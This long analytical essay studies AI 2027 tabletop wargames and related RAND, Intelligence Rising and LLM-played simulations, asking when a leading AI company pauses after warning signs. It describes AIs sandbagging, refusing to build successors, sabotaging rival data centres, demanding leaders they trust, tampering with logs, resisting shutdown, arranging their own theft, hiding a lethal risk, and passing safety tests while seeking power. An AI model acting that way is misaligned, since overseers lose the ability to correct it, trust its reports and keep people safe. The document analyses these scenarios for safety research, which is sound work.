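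In the invented round, a three-month pause leaves the leader one month behind. If the AI's sabotage cut the Chinese pace from 1 to 0.3, the leader would still be 1.1 months ahead after the same pause. An AI that refuses to work but also holds the rival back therefore removes most of the usual reason to fear a pause, though the company has to trust the AI's account of what it is doing in Chinese data centres.

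These refusals are strange warning signs because they reach the company openly and without any testing. What the leading-company player should conclude from one depends on whether aligned or misaligned AIs are more likely to refuse. If the player starts with an even chance that the AI is misaligned, and misaligned AIs hold back openly in 20 per cent of games and aligned ones in 10 per cent, a refusal raises the chance of misalignment to 67 per cent. If the two rates are reversed, it falls to 33 per cent. The Western players in the second game reacted as if misaligned AIs were more likely to refuse. The opposite is at least as plausible, since a scheming AI would rather do poor work quietly than announce it, as Agent-4 does in the scenario. In these stories the AI that held back was aligned twice and misaligned once, which is far too few cases to show which kind refuses more often.

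People in the discussion disagreed about whether real AIs would refuse to build their successors. One argument against refusal is that AIs face the same pressures that make humans race. An AI may reason that if it refuses, another company's AI will go ahead anyway, and training and selection favour AIs with convenient beliefs, such as that current alignment techniques will probably work on the next system. One reply was that humans race largely because they are unsure how real the danger is, and that this uncertainty should shrink as AIs get better at thinking, while human ability stays the same. Another objection was that refusal makes sense only if alignment is close to impossible, since a machine slightly cleverer than people might otherwise solve it. But a machine that solved alignment when its company had told it to work on capabilities would already be doing what the argument for refusal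 predicts.

A refusal by the AI matters to the company because it takes away the company's control over the decision. The leading-company player can retrain the AI to be more obedient, switch to an older system or accept the delay. If the AI is aligned, as it was in the second and third games, retraining is the response most likely to go wrong, because it would remove an objection the company should have listened to. No player reports which of these the company tried, but the repeated attempts to draw out the second AI's abilities suggest that its company did not stop using it.

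### The reasons players give

Fear of a rival is the only expected reason that any player gives outright, and only Mowshowitz gives it. He refers to the rivals only as "others", who could equally be American or Chinese companies. The game with the AI that wanted trustworthy leaders also had a race with China in its setting, but nobody says that the race influenced the company.

No account describes a company dismissing its warning signs for lack of evidence. In the game that comes closest, the Western players instead took an ambiguous sign at face value and were wrong. This is surprising, because much of the argument in *AI 2027* is about false alarms and odd results with innocent explanations. Facilitators may not have time to present evidence in enough detail for players to doubt it, or people who already take the danger seriously may not need much convincing.

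None of the players' accounts clearly shows someone continuing because they trusted existing alignment techniques. Mowshowitz did decide to trust the AIs, but he wasn't confident that the alignment team's methods worked. He trusted the AIs because the alternative was to lose, and he says that if the trust is misplaced, everyone is finished. A chief executive who believed the methods worked would react to new evidence against them, whereas Mowshowitz would still have the same reason to trust the AIs.

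No player reports obeying a government order either, though the government took over companies in two of the five games. In Mowshowitz's game the national project absorbed the companies, and in the game where the AI wanted trustworthy leaders the administration seized the company. After such a takeover it is unclear who the leading-company player is, and that player's choice may really be the President's. Mowshowitz's side made the only attempt to get a decision from the White House and got no reply.

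None of these accounts describes an AI arguing a chief executive out of a pause. The AIs in them influenced events by seeming helpful or by declining to work. The absence of such arguments probably reflects the accounts more than the games, because the other people at the table would miss private conversations between the AI player and the company.

Mowshowitz also gives a reason that isn't among the five expected ones. He did what he thought his character, Altman, would do, and so paid less attention to alignment. The caveats about role-play already discussed apply here. He therefore has two reasons for not stopping. One is the structure of the race, which would apply to anyone running the company, and the other is his idea of how Altman would act. A single game isn't enough to separate them.

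### Which games people write about

Five accounts are a small sample of the organisers' thirty-odd games, and probably a skewed one, because people tend to write up games that surprise them. Suppose six of thirty games had a striking twist, and players publicly described half of those but only one in twelve of the others. Three of the five published accounts would then be striking, and a reader would think 60 per cent of games take a strange turn when the true share is 20 per cent. Three of the five accounts here are in fact about an AI that unexpectedly held back. A game in which the safety team complained, the chief executive added some monitoring and China fell slightly further behind would also be useful evidence, but players would be unlikely to write it up.

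The missing games include some outside the organisers' own series. Sentient Futures, a group concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, ran the *AI 2027* exercise once unmodified, to learn how it worked, and published nothing about what happened. It then adapted the game for animal advocates and wrote at length about a session in Warsaw in September 2025. Players in that game agreed to pause AI development, but the agreement soon collapsed, and Sentient Futures doesn't say who proposed it or whether the AI companies kept to it.

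None of the five accounts ends with one person taking over the world, the outcome that the Win-Win Podcast advertised. Mowshowitz had heard that the one group with something like a national-security background had played a game that was hopeful in key ways, and he wanted to see whether that would happen again. Either some types of game are missing from the published accounts or the general descriptions exaggerate, and the accounts aren't enough to tell which.

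Some sessions run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they learned but not reveal who said it. One player who wrote about two games with altered starting conditions declined for this reason to name his role or his fellow players. A writer can still report that "the lab" continued, but the player running the company can't easily explain why, which is the detail that matters most here, without revealing who they were. Players who take the AI's role seem to be freer, or keener, to talk, but they see the game differently because they know the AI's goals all along and watch the company from outside.

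Records of real executives' exercises are harder to obtain. *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, an October 2026 Tom's Hardware article that draws on Axios, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have been privately working through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banks, telecommunications, power or water. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company runs preparedness exercises in which teams discuss a range of scenarios. Records of these exercises would come from the people whose choices *AI 2027* players try to imitate, but the scenarios in the article mostly begin after the catastrophe, when the decision about whether to slow down has already gone wrong.

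In the table, "not told" marks what an account leaves empty. For Adler's game it refers to the introductory post.

| Game and teller | The AI's real goals | Warning sign | Company's response | Reason given | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Curve, November 2024; Mowshowitz, playing OpenAI | "True morality" | Worries of the alignment team | Continue with added safeguards (inferred); a late pause, origin not told | Others would go ahead anyway; Altman would have done the same | Good, thanks to the dice |
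| Game told in June 2025; Adler, playing the AI | Own survival before humanity's good | Not told | Not told | Not told | Not told |
| Misaligned AIs decline to build successors, undated; probably an organiser | Misaligned | Not told | Halt imposed by someone else (the AIs); company's own move not told | Not told | Not told |
| AI announces that it is sandbagging, undated; apparently told at second hand | Aligned | The AI's own announcements | Continue (inferred from repeated attempts to elicit its abilities) | Not told | Not told |
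| AI demands leaders it can trust, undated; a participant, role not told | Faithful to its specification, with some gaming of scores | The AI's open refusal to work | Halt imposed by someone else (the AI); company's answer not told | Not told | Not told |

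## Games in which the starting conditions were changed

The organisers sometimes start the exercise with one government more cautious than they expect it to be in reality. The other players act as usual, so these games are a rough test of whether that government's caution is enough to stop the race. One player has described two of these games but did not say who played the leading company.

### A cautious America and a cautious China

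In the first game, the US government was far more competent and worried about AI than the player expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause held, and the humans won easily.

In the second game, "Optimal China", it was the Chinese government that was competent and worried. It considered both extinction by AI and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The people playing the AI companies, the safety community and Europe behaved as they expected their real counterparts to. The AI player drew the AIs' goals from a range of misaligned, aligned and mixed ones. The AIs won easily.

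The second game apparently had no pause, because a participant said afterwards that AIs in the public's hands hadn't affected the outcome much but could have "if a pause happened". In the first game, the leading company presumably stopped because governments had agreed that everybody would. Neither game therefore shows a leading-company player choosing to stop.

The player attributes the difference to bargaining power. The United States has more computing power and more influence over other countries. Without a deal, it probably wins the race and accepts some risk of an AI takeover, so China will sign almost anything that leaves it a share of the future. In the US-led game, China couldn't persuade even trading partners such as Brazil to back a counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. Even if a cautious China leads in safety and spends everything it has on closing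 the computing gap, it has nothing to offer a leading country that doesn't care about takeover risk.

Let *w* be the chance that the United States wins the race if no AI takes over, and *k* the chance of a takeover, and count control of the whole future as 1. Racing is then worth *w*(1 − *k*) to the United States and (1 − *w*)(1 − *k*) to China. With invented values of 0.9 for *w* and 0.1 for *k*, these come to 0.81 and 0.09. A pause that removed the risk and split the future equally would be worth 0.5 to each side, so China would sign and the United States would not. The United States would accept an equal split only if it put *k* above 0.44. Making China more worried would not produce a deal, because China already wants one.

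By the same numbers, both countries would do better under an unequal deal than by racing, with 85 per cent of the future going to the United States and 15 per cent to China. But the China in this game also refused to accept American dominance, which seems to rule out such a deal. A China that feared only extinction might have had more success. This is a guess, since the terms on offer in the game are unknown, but it suggests that the second game tested caution together with a refusal to accept American dominance.

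Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. In their reply to the account, the organisers agreed that China's position was rough, but said they would like to see whether it could win by pushing harder for a deal early on. The player answered that the scenario starts only about nine months before superintelligence, which leaves China little time. China could also play more boldly by making the race less attractive to the Americans. In the example above, a credible threat of sabotage that cut *w* to 0.5 would lower the value of racing to 0.45, and the equal split would become acceptable. Missiles did destroy data centres during the game, though the player doesn't say who fired them. With much of the world's existing computing power gone, Taiwan became even more important because its monthly chip output was a larger share of the total, but the AIs still won.

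### A warning sign that never arrived

The AI in the second game strongly wanted power but would pursue it only within certain ethical limits. It passed the American companies' safety tests because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which it would have avoided anyway.

A company that relies on such tests can become more confident for poor reasons. For example, it might think there is a 50 per cent chance that its AI is aligned, a 25 per cent chance that it is flagrantly misaligned and a 25 per cent chance that it is a restrained power-seeker. If the tests flag 80 per cent of flagrantly misaligned AIs and no others, a clean result lowers the chance that the AI is misaligned in either way from 50 to about 38 per cent, but raises the chance that it is a restrained power-seeker from 25 to about 31 per cent. A leading-company player who is told only that the AI passed has no reason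 to slow down. The player who described the game knew of no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, which he attributed to the difficulty of building suitable test situations, and he wasn't sure what to do about it.

Much of the harm seems to have come from the AIs' persuasion. Once AIs are capable enough, every important person needs AI advisers to keep up, and the AIs in the game used each conflict between humans to advance their own goals. An AI that followed its written specification and accepted correction could still become dangerous, because people under its influence would rewrite the specification to reflect its values. Such an AI would not have broken a rule at any step, so even a perfect test of obedience would not detect the problem. The player doubted whether real AIs will be as persuasive as those in the exercises. If they aren't, the second game overstates how easily a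 company could lose control without a warning sign.

The players modelled the rules the AIs should obey on OpenAI's published specification. To the extent that the AIs wanted to follow it, they put principles such as human rights first and their system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to a model) second. During a power struggle at one American company, it therefore mattered who physically controlled the computers and wrote the prompt. Whoever did so would also have decided whether to pause, and that person might not have been the chief executive. According to a participant, copies of the AI running in OpenAI's data centres made up 20 per cent of the world's AI population at the start and slightly more than half at one point, so the outcome of that struggle mattered a great deal.

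### Plan A and the exercises

The first game closely resembles a policy proposal by its organisers, the AI Futures Project. In *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development under joint supervision, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project calls this course "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

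The proposal and the game share an unusual assumption. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) explains that the proposal makes America wise "by narrative fiat" but requires its rivals to behave believably. The proposal predicts that China would agree because it shares many American worries and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. China's conduct in the first game fits that prediction. This is weak support, because the organisers probably judged what was believable in both cases, and a facilitator who expects China to sign may find it natural when the Chinese player does.

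The game can't show whether an American government would ever become so cautious, because the organisers assumed that at the start. Friedman makes the same objection to the proposal in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that a stress test can't assume the political change that the policy depends on. He reports that individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo defends the proposal in Axios' *First look*, saying it is still good to recommend what would work, even to an audience that probably won't listen. That is a reasonable defence of a recommendation, but a win in the first game still isn't a forecast.

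Friedman also reports that the authors put the chance of the agreement collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent. If that risk is spread evenly, it comes to about 6 per cent a year, or about 12 per cent over the two years covered by eight three-month rounds. A game of that length would usually end with the agreement intact even if it were about as likely as not to fail within the decade.

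The starting date matters too. In a reply under *Additional research for Plan A*, the project's list of open questions, one of the planners wrote that Plan A looks very good if it begins a year before "AC", apparently when AI can automate coding, and even better if it begins earlier. Secret projects become much more worrying if a deal starts at AC or later. The standard exercise opens with a superhuman coder already built, so its players negotiate at a stage the planners consider late. Alexander says that preparing the technology to monitor data centres would take one or two years, but "Optimal China" had only nine months. A deal in that game would have needed cruder checks, such as switching chips off.

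The first game tried out an idea like Plan A, but the AI Futures Project doesn't appear to cite its exercises as support for the proposal. It did list wargames among the sources of *AI 2027*. In its list of further work on Plan A, the project says that nobody has publicly "gamed out" rival plans in as much depth, but it is referring to written scenarios and asks for more of those.

The player's use of the name "Plan A" doesn't show whether the game or the proposal came first, because the team was already using the labels Plan A to Plan D internally before the proposal, as Marsh explains in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, an earlier guest post on the project's blog. Plan B is the "burn the lead" policy that Kokotajlo described. In Plan C, worried companies lead the race and try to buy time for alignment with little government involvement. In Plan D, the leading company is unconcerned.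 Marsh considered C and D the most likely and A the least. Both altered games changed a government's attitude, but Plans C and D differ in the company's attitude, and no account describes a pair of games that varies that.

### A written scenario with a shorter lead

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* changes the size of the lead, but it is a story set in the world of *AI 2027*, not the result of a game. One author wrote it, with Kokotajlo and Lifland heavily involved in choosing what happens. Two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, enter 2027 only one month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 doesn't accept being shut down. The author also made alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and AI persuasion more important, so the story differs from *AI 2027* in at least five ways, not only in the size of the lead.

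NeuroMorph gets the first clear warning when its AI removes a rarely used safety check from hospital software to make it run faster, and four patients die. The logs show that the AI knew about the risk of overdoses and didn't tell the engineers. NeuroMorph takes the model off the market, raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4 to 9 per cent and retrains the model. Because OpenBrain's lead is growing, NeuroMorph then uses the new version internally, even though it can't rule out that the misalignment has only become subtler. OpenBrain locks Agent-4's shared memory after a safety memo leaks, but it is the President who eventually orders the shutdown.

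In the invented round, each month of a complete stop shortens the lead by one month, however large the lead was. A company two months ahead can stop for two months before a rival catches up, but a company one month ahead has only about four weeks to learn what is wrong. With more rivals, it is also more likely that at least one carries on while the leader pauses. If each of two rivals independently had a 60 per cent chance of carrying on, the chance that at least one did so would be 84 per cent.

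Whether four weeks is enough depends on who does the testing. In the story, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to examine each other. Within a week, they run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to formulate. A one-month lead would be too short for humans to do the same work, so a company with a small lead is under pressure to rely on AI testers. In this case, one of the testers is Agent-4, the model under suspicion, which has already tampered with its logs. The results are too ambiguous for human scientists to be certain, although Elara-3 is increasingly sure that Agent-4 is hostile.

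Delay also gives a hostile AI time to act. In the story, researchers circulate their memo at the end of September, and the shutdown comes in late October. By then, Agent-4 has foreseen the danger and let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. Kokotajlo admits that the version of Agent-4 in the original slowdown ending, which "just rolls over and dies", is unrealistic. This gives a player running the leading company more reason to stop completely and early, and less reason to accept compromises that leave the system running while the company investigates.

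Close domestic rivals can make a pause less damaging to the country, even though they make it more damaging to the company. In the invented round, rebuilding from an older system cut the lead over China from two months to 0.2. If the country could instead switch to a trustworthy domestic model one month behind, its lead would immediately fall to one month, then recover to about two by the end of the round at the leader's usual pace. In the story, the United States can fall back on Elara-3, but it still drops behind China because the theft has helped the Chinese.

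The two decision-makers therefore need different amounts of evidence. In Mowshowitz's game, a company should hold back alone if *v*(1 − *r*) > 1 − *q*, where *q* is the chance that its own AI is hostile, *r* is the chance that the rival's AI is hostile, and *v* is the value of a domestic rival's win relative to the company's own. If *r* is 30 per cent, a chief executive who sets *v* at 0.3 should stop only if *q* is above 79 per cent, while a President who sets *v* at 0.9 should stop once *q* passes 37 per cent. The White House in the story acts when it judges Agent-4 "more likely than not to be misaligned", which is between those two figures, so on these values the President would stop and the chief executive would carry on.

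The author gave race dynamics little emphasis, since OpenBrain in *AI 2027* already devotes only 3 per cent of its computing power to alignment. He expected larger effects from powerful products reaching the public sooner, which alerts society, and from having several different models, which makes it more likely that one is aligned. The story therefore can't be used as evidence on whether a shorter lead makes a leading company less cautious.

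The rapid upheaval followed by a grand treaty struck Kokotajlo as too fast and too optimistic, but he took it seriously because things like this happen "quite often" in the exercises. He had earlier said that most games produce strong demand for a deal, and this comment suggests that players sometimes sign one. However, he was speaking from memory and gave no count, and he didn't say whether the company had slowed down before the treaty.

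### What two games can show about cause

The two games that were played differed in more than which government was cautious. Some or all of the players were different, the AI's goals were drawn again, and the facilitator had to make new rulings. Nobody has reported repeating either version. The AI's goals matter especially, because an AI that happened to be benevolent might have produced a good ending to "Optimal China" without anybody pausing, so who won is a poor measure of how cautious the players were.

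Chance alone could easily produce this pattern. If it made no difference which government was cautious and humans won half of all games, a win in the first version and a loss in the second would happen one time in four. A more convincing result would need at least three games of each version. If humans won all three US-led games and lost all three China-led games, three wins and three losses would divide that way by chance only one time in twenty.

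The player's explanation deserves more weight than the score because the reason he gives for why China lacked leverage would also apply to other games that start with the same distribution of computing power. But it is one participant's interpretation, and a more inventive player in China's role might have found a way around the problem.

An experiment could separate the effects of lead, strength of evidence and government attitude by giving each of them two settings.

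| Condition | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the nearest rival | One month | Six months |
| Evidence of misalignment | One alarm from a probe, with a plausible innocent explanation | Several alarms, and copies of the AI contradicting one another about past work |
| Government attitude | The President refuses to intervene | The President offers to bind domestic rivals and seek a deal with China |

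The organisers would randomly assign players to the eight combinations of these settings, and nobody would play the company twice. Each facilitator would run all eight equally often and follow written rules on the losses and benefits of a month's pause. The session would begin shortly before the warning sign, and the player would write down a plan before and after seeing it, so that players who already intended to stop aren't counted as convinced by the evidence. The AI would follow a script until the decision. The facilitator could then roll for its true goals, using odds that match the strength of the evidence. An observer who doesn't know the settings would record whether the suspect system was still doing research a month later.

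Because every session includes one setting of each condition, the same sessions can answer all three questions. Four sessions for each combination would make 32 in all, roughly the number of games the organisers have already run. That would give them about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a condition that raised the pause rate from 20 to 70 per cent. Detecting a rise from 20 to 40 per cent would take about 160 sessions, or 480 if each condition were tested in a separate experiment.

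The conditions may also affect one another. A President who binds domestic rivals should matter much more when those rivals are one month behind than when they're six months behind. Measuring this interaction as precisely as the effect of a single condition takes about four times as many sessions.

Repeated sessions are feasible. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants on one scenario at RAND, an American research institute. Shorter games would also help. Someone who had played both the project's wargame and a similar 90-minute one thought he had perhaps learned about as much from the short one. The organisers could also give several leading-company players the same evidence in separate rooms, and so collect several decisions from each session. This would remove the bargaining with presidents and rivals that decided "Optimal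 China", so they would still need some full-length games to check whether people who stop when alone also stop when playing with others.

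## Similar games run by others or played by language models

Groups other than the AI Futures Project also run games about dangerous AI. If their games produced the same behaviour, that would be stronger evidence than more sessions of one design, but most of them leave out either the head of an AI company or the warning sign.

### Officials and an AI that has already escaped

Robot Insurgency belongs to RAND's Infinite Potential series of two-hour exercises, in which players recommend a response to an AI crisis. *Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs over two months starting in spring 2025. All the players played senior officials at a US National Security Council meeting. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor, and nobody played an AI developer. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were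 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later in the game, players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories. OpenBrain, by contrast, knows which system is under suspicion, but nobody has been hurt and the danger may not be real.

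The players' preferred response depended on who they thought was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move on Taiwan, but if a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They could hardly do both, so they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Similarly, extra monitoring probably appeals to players running the leading company because it seems sensible whether or not the AI is hostile.

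Once the players knew that the attacker was an AI, all four groups wanted to strike back, with ideas ranging from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four also wanted a back channel to China. Yet in every run at least some players argued that AI development for cyberdefence had to continue, because defending against AI attacks would probably require more AI. Smith and colleagues do not include a general halt to training in their list of capabilities and plans from the discussions. Many players also noted that the people who understand AI models mostly work in private companies, and some suggested partnerships with them. In that situation, the government might therefore tell a leading company to lend its engineers and keep developing AI.

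This is weak evidence about what officials would demand. RAND's notetakers recorded the issues, capabilities and plans that came up, but did not count decisions. The format also encourages players to list things the government should build in advance. An order to stop training is a decision, so it might not appear on such a list even if players favoured it. The designers also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

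RAND's synthesis on loss of control (2026) covers 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios, including "Cyber Surprise" and "Remote Control". Robot Insurgency is not one of the scenarios, so these games are in addition to the four runs. RAND asked players for immediate and longer-term responses, but its summary again gives no tally of what they chose.

A second RAND synthesis, *Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026), also covers 26 games. Both sets include a scenario about business and civil society, so some games may appear in both, and the combined total may be less than 52. Players in the second set saw no easy answer to competition with China, because adopting AI faster could destabilise the United States and slowing down could weaken its economic and geopolitical position. Their dilemma was about adopting AI, not about a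 model that showed signs of misalignment, but a President's player who felt the same way would be reluctant to back a company that wanted to stop.

Some of RAND's recommendations apply more directly to the company. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, drew on literature, interviews and five tabletop exercises. They suggest that frontier developers set up formal escalation routes, so that an alarm reaches somebody who can act on it, and document safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company. Suppose that everyone at OpenBrain agrees there is a 30 per cent chance that Agent-4 is hostile. The work continues if the safety team has to show that Agent-4 is probably hostile, but stops if the company has to show that the chance is below 5 per cent. The exercises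 don't show whether players would accept such a rule, and in *AI 2027* the burden of proof falls on the worried researchers.

### What firms said about safety and what they spent

The most relevant evidence about how players run AI companies comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game about possible AI futures. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. The facilitators recall that firms stressed safety when dealing with governments but often gave it low priority internally. All the games took place before *AI 2027* came out, so the scenario cannot have influenced the players. This suggests that a player running the leading company would tend to continue development while promising to be careful, and that counting players'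 announcements would overstate their caution. But these recollections don't include a count of how often this happened, and neglecting safety in general is different from ignoring a particular failed test. Mowshowitz, for instance, gave alignment limited attention but did not ignore his alignment team.

### How a role brief can settle the choice

Players' instructions may matter as much as the evidence they see, and those in Contrary Sim, a web game set in a world inspired by *AI 2027*, are unusually explicit. Contrary Research, the research arm of the venture capital firm Contrary, appears to have made the game for a retreat, though the home page doesn't name an individual designer. Five human teams play the United States, China, OpenBrain, a safety-focused rival called Prometheus and a coalition led by Europe. The game starts in mid-2026 and has six rounds, each covering about six months.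 In each round, the teams negotiate and then secretly submit up to three actions, and an AI game master decides the combined outcome.

The game has no dice. Its opening timeline includes the discovery, in late 2027, that the most advanced AI is scheming against its creators while appearing compliant. An OpenBrain team therefore knows before its first move that its AI may well be treacherous, while players of the AI Futures Project's exercise can only suspect it. Other things being equal, that knowledge should make the team more cautious.

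The team's private brief, headed *OpenBrain*, instead gives the company reasons to keep going. To win, it has to stay at the frontier, grow revenue, stay free from regulation and keep its best people. The brief describes the safety team as raising alarms "you'd rather not hear". The public rules give OpenBrain one more condition, "Don't build something you can't control", that the private brief omits. The brief does warn that unaddressed safety concerns are a vulnerability and that the company will be "holding the bomb" if Agent-3 has real alignment problems. This would give a thoughtful team a reason to slow down, but the team would earn no points directly for doing so.

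*Prometheus AI* involves the same race but gives players different goals. The first scored metric is the actual safety of the company's deployed systems. Each team starts with four scores out of 100, and for some of them, falling below a minimum causes the company a serious setback.

| Company | Scored metric | Starting score | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | Capability lead | 80 | 50: loses the frontier |
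| OpenBrain | Revenue | 60 | None given |
| OpenBrain | Regulatory freedom | 55 | 30: effective nationalisation |
| OpenBrain | Talent retention | 65 | None given |
| Prometheus | Alignment quality | 75 | None given |
| Prometheus | Capability parity with OpenBrain | 55 | 40: no longer a frontier company |
| Prometheus | Policy influence | 65 | None given |
| Prometheus | Funding runway | 45 | 25: emergency fundraising, layoffs or acquisition |

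Suppose that pausing for one round lowers either company's capability by 12 points and its revenue or funding by 8, and raises its goodwill with the government by 4. The average of OpenBrain's four scores falls by 4 points. If the pause also raises Prometheus's alignment quality by 20 points, its average rises by 1. Since the highest composite score wins, the same decision on the same evidence would help Prometheus win and set OpenBrain back. The rules don't specify these effects or how the composite is calculated, but in any case OpenBrain has no alignment score that could offset the losses.

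Given the starting scores and 12 points a round, OpenBrain could pause for two rounds and still be at the frontier with 56 points, while Prometheus could pause for only one. Yet OpenBrain gets no direct credit for pausing. This may be a fair picture of a market leader, but the designers built it into the rules.

No results from Contrary Sim have been published, so its briefs show how a game could steer players, but not whether it did. The AI Futures Project gives a lighter instruction. A player told only "you are the CEO of OpenBrain" has to guess what that person wants, as Mowshowitz did with Altman. RAND's players had even more freedom, since they represented the interests of their office without having to imitate anyone who had held it. A written win condition removes the guesswork, but how often players pause then depends heavily on what the designer decided a chief executive cares about.

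An organiser could measure this effect by giving half the players a brief that includes the line about control and the other half a brief without it. The AI Futures Project would need about 80 games with each brief to detect a rise in the pause rate from 20 to 40 per cent. Human players are unlikely to play 160 four-hour games to test one sentence.

### Companies played by their own models

Language models could play that many games quickly, but nobody appears to have published results from an automated version of the *AI 2027* exercise.

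The nearest substitute is an open-source simulation from May 2026 in which Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. The makers ran dozens of games, each with three one-year turns. In each turn a company can take up to two of seven actions, which include buying computing power, lobbying its government and undermining a competitor. A company cannot pause or retrain, and it never receives evidence that its own system is misaligned, so the simulation in this form cannot show how a leading company responds to a warning sign.

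In this game, changing the scoring easily changed the models' behaviour. The designers scored each company partly on its resources and partly on "alignment", meaning how well other models judged it to have behaved. The players bought more computing power and invested more when resources counted for more, and they sent each other more honest messages and showed more restraint in the race when alignment counted for more. A caution rate from such a game would therefore depend on the weight the designers gave to each part of the score.

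DeepSeek's model repeatedly made its company more transparent and democratic than its assigned values called for. The game's makers don't know why, but suggest that the design may encourage good behaviour or that China may gain from an American slowdown. The model may also have been falling back on habits from its training. Claude, GPT and Gemini sit on the judging panels, so three of the four players are scored partly by versions of themselves. Claude's company consistently improved the most. This doesn't prove favouritism, but using judges unrelated to any player would remove the doubt.

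*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tests language models in a much simpler game that does contain the basic choice between speed and safety. Two to five companies race over repeated rounds, and each can develop slowly and safely or go faster at the risk of losing its final reward. A stripped-down version shows the incentives. Suppose that a fast company always beats a slow one, and let *p* be the chance that going fast destroys its prize. If all *n* companies are careful, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A company that breaks ranks wins for certain but keeps the prize only with probability 1 − *p*, so it gains by racing when

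1 − *p* > 1/*n*.

If the other companies are careful, a company does better by racing when the risk of ruin is below 50 per cent with two companies, or below 80 per cent with five. If another company is racing, a careful company gets nothing, so racing is better unless ruin is certain. Yet all the companies would do better if they were all careful than if they all raced. A player has to work this out to make a deliberate choice, but in the study, models that recalled the rules well could still be poor at calculating expected payoffs and keeping track of the state of the game. Their later actions could change when the experimenters supplied correct arithmetic or changed how the models expressed their answers, even though the rules stayed the same. A move that looks reckless may therefore result from a mistake in arithmetic.

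The experimenters tested seven models and compared their sequences of moves with published data from human players. As the paper's title indicates, the humans were more diverse, while the leading models followed extreme policies, presumably meaning that they stuck closely to one course. Models with similar overall rates of caution also differed greatly in how they responded to opponents and to being ahead or behind. The response to being ahead matters most for whether a leading company slows down, and an average rate of caution doesn't show it.

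Uniform behaviour also undermines the main advantage of automated games, which is that researchers can run many of them. Repeated runs of one model resemble games under one facilitator, so the same correction applies, with *r* now measuring how alike one model's runs are. With seven models, 1,000 runs each and an *r* of 0.3, the 7,000 runs carry about as much information as 23 independent games. More runs of the same models hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent games can never exceed the number of models divided by *r*. If each model always made the same choice, *r* would be 1 and the 7,000 runs would be equivalent to seven independent games.

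Even those seven would be the opinions of unusual players. A language model released well after April 2025 has probably read *AI 2027* and a good deal of commentary on it. Its developer has also trained it to respond to questions about dangerous AI in ways the company finds acceptable, so it may play a more careful chief executive than its developer has. The prompt also affects the model's choice, as the scoring experiments showed. Researchers can easily vary the prompt and see how much the choice changes, which makes models useful for finding out which parts of a brief matter before people play the game.

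Models could also make a small number of human games more informative. The organisers would give a model the same starting position, evidence and brief as each human player, then use the model's average over many runs to correct for luck in the human sample. The gain depends on how well the model predicts individual decisions. If humans and the model each pause in 20 per cent of games and make the same choice in 80 per cent of them, 25 human games would be as informative as about 29 without the model. If they agree in 95 per cent, the 25 games would be as informative as about 87. Agreement alone can mislead, because a model that never paused would also match the humans 80 per cent of the time but add no information. To try this on the *AI 2027* exercise, the organisers would first need a written record of what each leading-company player knew and decided.

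## What real developers have said and done on similar evidence

Between April and July 2026, AI systems under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their tests and into other organisations' computers. The two companies then faced a milder version of the choice in the game, with real victims and real money at stake. The games can be checked against how the companies reacted, and against what people at such companies expect an employer to do once AI has taken over its research, a stage no company has reached.

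### A third of a three-month lead

Not long before July 2026, Kokotajlo gave a talk to about 100 people, some 40 per cent of them staff of frontier AI companies. He asked for a show of hands on how many months ahead of its rivals a company will be when it fully automates its own AI research, and how much of that lead it would voluntarily give up to slow down and develop more safely. The typical answer was a lead of about three months, of which the company would give up only a third. Kokotajlo recalled the vote on a podcast, presumably The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026). The figures come from a paraphrase in a Hungarian news article, Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?*, and nobody appears to have published a count.

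If its rival keeps moving at a pace of 1, as in the invented round, a company can use up a month of lead by stopping completely for one month or by working at half the rival's pace for two. The lead in that round is two months, so a third of it is about 20 days, less than a quarter of a three-month turn. A player who shares the audience's view can act on it only if the facilitator allows a pause within a turn.

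Kokotajlo thinks a month is far too little. Two of the two-week halts he described to 80,000 Hours in July 2026 would use it up. He also expects "safety taxes", the unavoidable extra resources needed to make a system safe, such as computing power that lengthens a training run. These would take time from the same month.

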